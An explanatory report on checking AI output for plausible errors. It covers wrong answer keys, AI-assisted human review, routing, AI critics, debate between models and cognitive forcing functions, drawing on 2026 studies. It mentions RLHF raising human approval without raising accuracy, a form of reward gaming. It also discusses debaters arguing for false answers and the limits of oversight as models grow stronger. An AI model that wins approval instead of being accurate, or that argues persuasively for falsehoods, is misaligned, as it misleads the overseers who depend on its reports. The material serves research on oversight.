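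Finally, the checker itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean cut up text. Lean's logical rules gave an empty string where its compiled code gave the whole text, so the researchers could "prove" that an empty string wasn't empty. Since anything follows from a contradiction, they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Even before the fix, anyone who used Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen a suspicious extra one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes listing the axioms among its basic checks, along with making sure that the code compiles and that the file with the main theorem is part of what Lean checks.

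### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key's reliability depends on who wrote it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical results that were hard to guess, to avoid disputes over whether two formulas were equivalent.

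At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, all of those answers from Astra were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The specialists had made plausible errors in their own fields, and these were found only because a model's answers differed from the answer key.

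This will happen more often as models improve. Suppose 4% of the solutions in an answer key are wrong, the model's errors are independent of the key's, and the model and the key never give the same wrong answer.

| Model's error rate | Answers that don't match the key | Mismatches where the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 12% |
| 10% | 14% | 29% |
| 2% | 6% | 68% |

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, a teacher who always trusts the key is right in most cases with the weakest model, but marks down a correct answer in about two out of three cases with the strongest.

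Checking only the mismatches biases the model's score upward, because correcting the key can then raise the score but not lower it. If the model and the key share a mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. The Astra corrections may well all be right, but rechecking some of the matching answers would give a better idea of how many errors remain in the key.

To settle a disagreement between a model's answer and the answer key fairly, researchers can first check whether both address the same question. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted more than one answer. If the question is clear, a third expert can solve the problem without seeing either answer or, without knowing which solution came from the model, look for the first step where the two differ. It also helps to test that step on a simple case with a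 known result. If the key was wrong, the researchers should correct it and re-mark every model, not just the one whose answer exposed the error.

A correct final answer can come from an invalid argument, so *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, calls for graders to examine the assumptions and look for missing steps too. This requires graders to read the argument, which checking only the final number was supposed to avoid.

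### Work that has no such check

A program or an answer key cannot show whether a business strategy will work or which research question is best to ask next. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

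METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found something similar in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is probably partly because developers can use program-checked rewards for maths problems but not for research ideas. If so, plausible errors will become rare first in the work where people can already catch them most easily.

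Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks people make too much of the distinction between verifiable and unverifiable tasks. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that models are also improving quickly at hard-to-verify tasks, where they are only a couple of years behind. He may be right about the trend. But evidence of progress on these tasks comes largely from human judgements, and the RLHF experiments showed that human approval can rise while accuracy stays the same. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers had to find something wrong with them, so their judgement is easier to trust than if they had merely found nothing to object to.

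Most open-ended work contains parts that someone can check. If a report recommends that a company expand into Brazil, an analyst can recalculate the sales forecast, look up the tax rates and read the cited sources, much as the better AI reviewers of scientific papers did. Asking a model in a separate conversation for the strongest case against expansion may show how much its advice depends on how the question was asked. These checks don't settle whether the company should expand. If it does, it will find out whether the expansion was profitable, but not what it would have earned otherwise.

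## Whether AI help and slower thinking improve human review

When no test, proof or answer key can settle whether a piece of work is right, a person has to judge it. An organisation can try to improve that person's judgement by giving them an AI assistant or by changing how they review. The argument for an assistant is that people and models may make different mistakes, so the two together could do better than either alone (complementarity).

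### Help that hides the model's errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others were factual questions. Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two kinds of help. Each group's most common answer counted as its judgement.

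For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short argument for each. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the ones where its repeated answers agreed, and left the rest to the person.

| Accuracy of the group | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude: no help** | 36.7% | 76.2% | 62.5% |
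| **Claude: suggested answers** | 20.6% | 83.5% | 61.7% |
| **Gemini: no help** | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| **Gemini: subtasks** | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

(The "no help" rows describe the same judgements, divided according to which items each model got wrong.)

Overall accuracy barely moved, which hides two large changes in opposite directions. Let q₀ be people's accuracy on the items that the model got wrong, and q₁ their accuracy on the items it got right. Claude got 34.7% of the items wrong, so

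Overall accuracy = 0.347 × q₀ + 0.653 × q₁

Without help: 0.347 × 0.367 + 0.653 × 0.762 = 0.625

With suggested answers: 0.347 × 0.206 + 0.653 × 0.835 = 0.617

The suggestions added 4.8 points to overall accuracy through the items that Claude got right and subtracted 5.6 points through those it got wrong. A company that already has Claude's answers gains nothing when people repeat the correct ones. It needs people to catch the errors, and the suggestions made them much worse at that. Out of 1,000 items, the unaided group would correct 127 of Claude's 347 errors, and the group with suggestions only 71.

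Someone who always knew whether to trust Claude or the unaided group would be right on 78.0% of items (Claude's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that only the people got right). With the suggestions, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 72.4%, because people then made more of the same errors as Claude.

The effects also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a set of 120 questions about bias and fairness. Suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions and 6.2 points on questions about deception. On detailed plans that would have been unsafe for the robot to carry out, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks. However, people became better at approving safe plans.

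Offering alternatives did little to protect people from a wrong suggestion. When Claude's list for a deception question included the right answer but didn't rank it first, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose it, on questions where random guessing would have been right about half the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't following it. Either Claude's arguments for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or whatever misled Claude misled them too.

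In one of these items, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Two of the three who saw Claude's suggestions called it honest, even though the suggestions included an argument that the earlier reply had implied the user was male.

Subtasks could mislead people even when the model had produced the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini had identified the right director, but the three raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact and reached a different wrong answer.

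These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study, and there is no record that they assigned people at random. The unaided judgements about robots came from only 11 people, so a few careful raters could have made a noticeable difference. The two kinds of help also came from different models, so the results can't show which kind is better.

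The assistants could not search the web, either. For two datasets that supplied almost 40% of the items, the researchers divided the items by how a version of each model with web search answered them. The large loss on factual questions may therefore be due more to poorly equipped assistants than to a general problem with AI help.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder version of the same pattern. Participants saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They improved mainly by accepting good suggestions. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance.

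Xu and colleagues also had a model split the task into subtasks, which raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on three tests of spotting deception. In those tests, the model based the subtasks on the conversations' topics, such as gardening advice. No subtask was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people answered them without considering that question.

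### Choosing between the person and the model

Another approach, called routing, is to collect the person's and the AI's answers independently and have a program choose between them. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing the person, but the program has to identify when the person is more likely to be right.

Shi and colleagues tested several routing rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test for each combination, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources. The rules relied on confidence, which was a weak guide to which answers were correct. Claude stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

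One rule measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed, so it misses consistent errors, as semantic entropy does. In 39 cases, people correctly judged a robot's task unsafe, but the rule kept Claude's wrong answer because Claude had given it all five times.

Routing worked better in an earlier study at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and human raters check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The AI was right on 87.7% and a majority vote of the raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the raters' votes for those 280 and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

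The AI's confidence was a better guide here, because the AI's accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain of 1.6 points is probably slightly overstated. When Xu and colleagues tried routing on a wider range of tasks, it added only 0.4 points.

People are still worth including because they share fewer errors with a model than another model does. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between people's and models' correctness was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude and Gemini. Someone who always picked the correct answer when one was available would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two models and at least 78.1% with the people and either model. This advantage is lost if the people see the model's answer first and adopt it.

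### Evidence without a verdict

Many AI tools explain their answers to help users notice bad reasoning, but a plausible error usually comes with a plausible explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. It also describes five experiments, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

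Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an explanation help raters. Their AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups saw different parts of this output for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the hidden verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no harm. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right more often when the AI was right (86%), but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, much as in Shi and colleagues' study.

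Quotations probably help because they give people something to check without telling them what to conclude. They are also quick to compare with the sentence being checked. But the system still selects the quotations, and a one-sided selection could mislead people even if it gives no verdict.

Accuracy on the full set rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the researchers used the votes of raters who saw this evidence to judge the low-confidence sentences. Some of that rise may have come from practice, because people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate on the low-confidence sentences. An assistant that helps a new employee may therefore make the same person less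 accurate a few months later, so an employer would have to keep testing whether it helps.

### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible faults and leaves the decision to a person. AI reviewers of scientific papers work this way, and the best find most planted errors. It is less clear how much seeing the criticisms improves human review.

The best-known early example is CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved the work of individual reviewers, but reviewers working with it did no better than it did alone. Jain and colleagues also describe a trade-off between finding more faults and avoiding invented ones. A plausible false alarm can lead someone to "correct" work that was right.

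More recent tools have had some success. In *ExCritique* (2026), people searched large numbers of AI-written explanations for flaws. In a short timed task, those using an interactive display found more faulty explanations than those using a simpler tool.

Reviewers can also adopt an AI critic's judgement instead of using it to inform their own. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 people AI assistants to help them find harmful behaviour in shopping chatbots. One assistant suggested ways to provoke failures, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. The share of attempts that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but people often accepted the assistants' assessments and draft reports with few changes. The assistants were more useful for finding possible failures than for encouraging people to judge them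 carefully.

### Debate between models

In an AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers proposed this in 2018 on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find an error alone might recognise it once one of the debaters points it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In another condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which was right half the time, and answered the judge's questions.

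| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Single advocate** | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| **Debate, then a group vote** | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| **Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence** | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A gain of 16 points is large, but the judges in the debate condition started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so they had more room to improve. The five experiments had 507 participants, about 100 in each, and with so few people a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The votes were more accurate, although they reused judgements from the same experiments. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

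Debate also helped in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after they heard from a single AI advocate. But in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, seeing one argument for each side made no difference to accuracy, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. The raters may have ignored both arguments. Debates with several rounds may work better because each side can answer the other, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

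According to Carro and colleagues, experiments up to 2024 mostly found a benefit when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. An honest debater can quote the text, and a dishonest one can't easily explain the quote away. When both sides have only arguments, the judge has to rely more on which argument sounds right.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model is risky. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in groups of three, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern.

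Debate may also work less well as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways to oversee an AI system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

### Considering the opposite

Teaching people logic doesn't reliably remove belief bias, and the caution that follows a visible failure seems to fade quickly. Researchers have therefore tried to build extra thinking into the review itself. In one method, called "consider the opposite", reviewers ask what would be true if the answer were wrong. Psychologists found in the 1980s that this can reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

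*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reading a model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. Using GPT-3.5, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three of the four. Participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them read the arguments first, and the other half went straight to the questioning.

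The people who had read both arguments finished with 73% correct and the others with 69%, but the two groups' improvement from their first answers didn't differ significantly. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting everything the model suggested. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). They also moved less towards the model's answer in general.

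The suggested answers in the study by Shi and colleagues had the opposite effect, so this result is promising for catching plausible errors. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong. Reading both arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall, because they became more doubtful about a model that was usually right.

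A reviewer can also come up with the counterarguments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. The most effective methods were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. This matters at work because people can skip a step they dislike.

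### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are procedures that interrupt a quick judgement. One of the simplest is to make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's. This preserves an independent opinion that others can compare with the model's, even if the reviewer later changes their mind.

Answering first doesn't stop people from deferring to the model, though. Everyone in the experiment with GPT-3.5 had to give their own answer first and state how likely they thought it was to be right. The probability they gave the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81% after they talked to the model. The experiment had no group that skipped answering first, so we can't tell whether people would have deferred more without it.

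Experts may hold on to their first opinion more firmly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They noticed 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They rarely changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong. This protected them from many of the errors they hadn't noticed, but it meant they made little use of the AI's correct ratings.

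Tests of forcing functions have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that they reduce over-reliance on single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. These methods did worst with people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need the most help. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and warns that doctors can develop "alert fatigue" when a system interrupts them too often.

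### More time and compulsory checks

Giving people more time to find errors is expensive and doesn't always work. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each for about 20 minutes per question. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and then searched the web. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate.

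The research took roughly 1,700 hours in total. The freelancers with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found support for some of the claims in an answer and taken it as support for the conclusion. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would have led a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

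Ten other freelancers did the same research without seeing an AI's answer, and they also got 73% right. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than almost everyone. The group was too small to show that working without an AI's answer is better. But their answers were independent of GPT-4's, which makes them more useful for finding its errors than equally accurate answers from people who had seen what it wrote.

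Shi and colleagues likewise found that large increases in time spent didn't consistently come with higher accuracy. Extra time is most likely to help when the reviewer has a specific way to test the answer, as the programmers who found silent defects did.

A compulsory checkpoint halts work until a person approves it, but it can't ensure that the person checks the work first. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a literature review system with three such checkpoints for about 15 minutes. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its AI-written summaries without further human checking. The survey measured participants' opinions of the summaries, not whether they had read the sources, but a checkpoint won't catch many errors if reviewers see no need to look for them.

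A good checklist requires the reviewer to record something specific, such as the sentence in a source that supports each claim, which makes it harder to approve work without checking it. Doctors and pilots have used checklists for decades to interrupt routine judgement, but there is little evidence on how many plausible errors checklists catch in AI output. They seem best suited to omissions, such as the missing preregistration statement in Litvak's test, because they can remind the reviewer to look for something that isn't on the page. A checklist can't include an error that nobody has thought of, and people who fill in the same one every day may start ticking boxes without looking.
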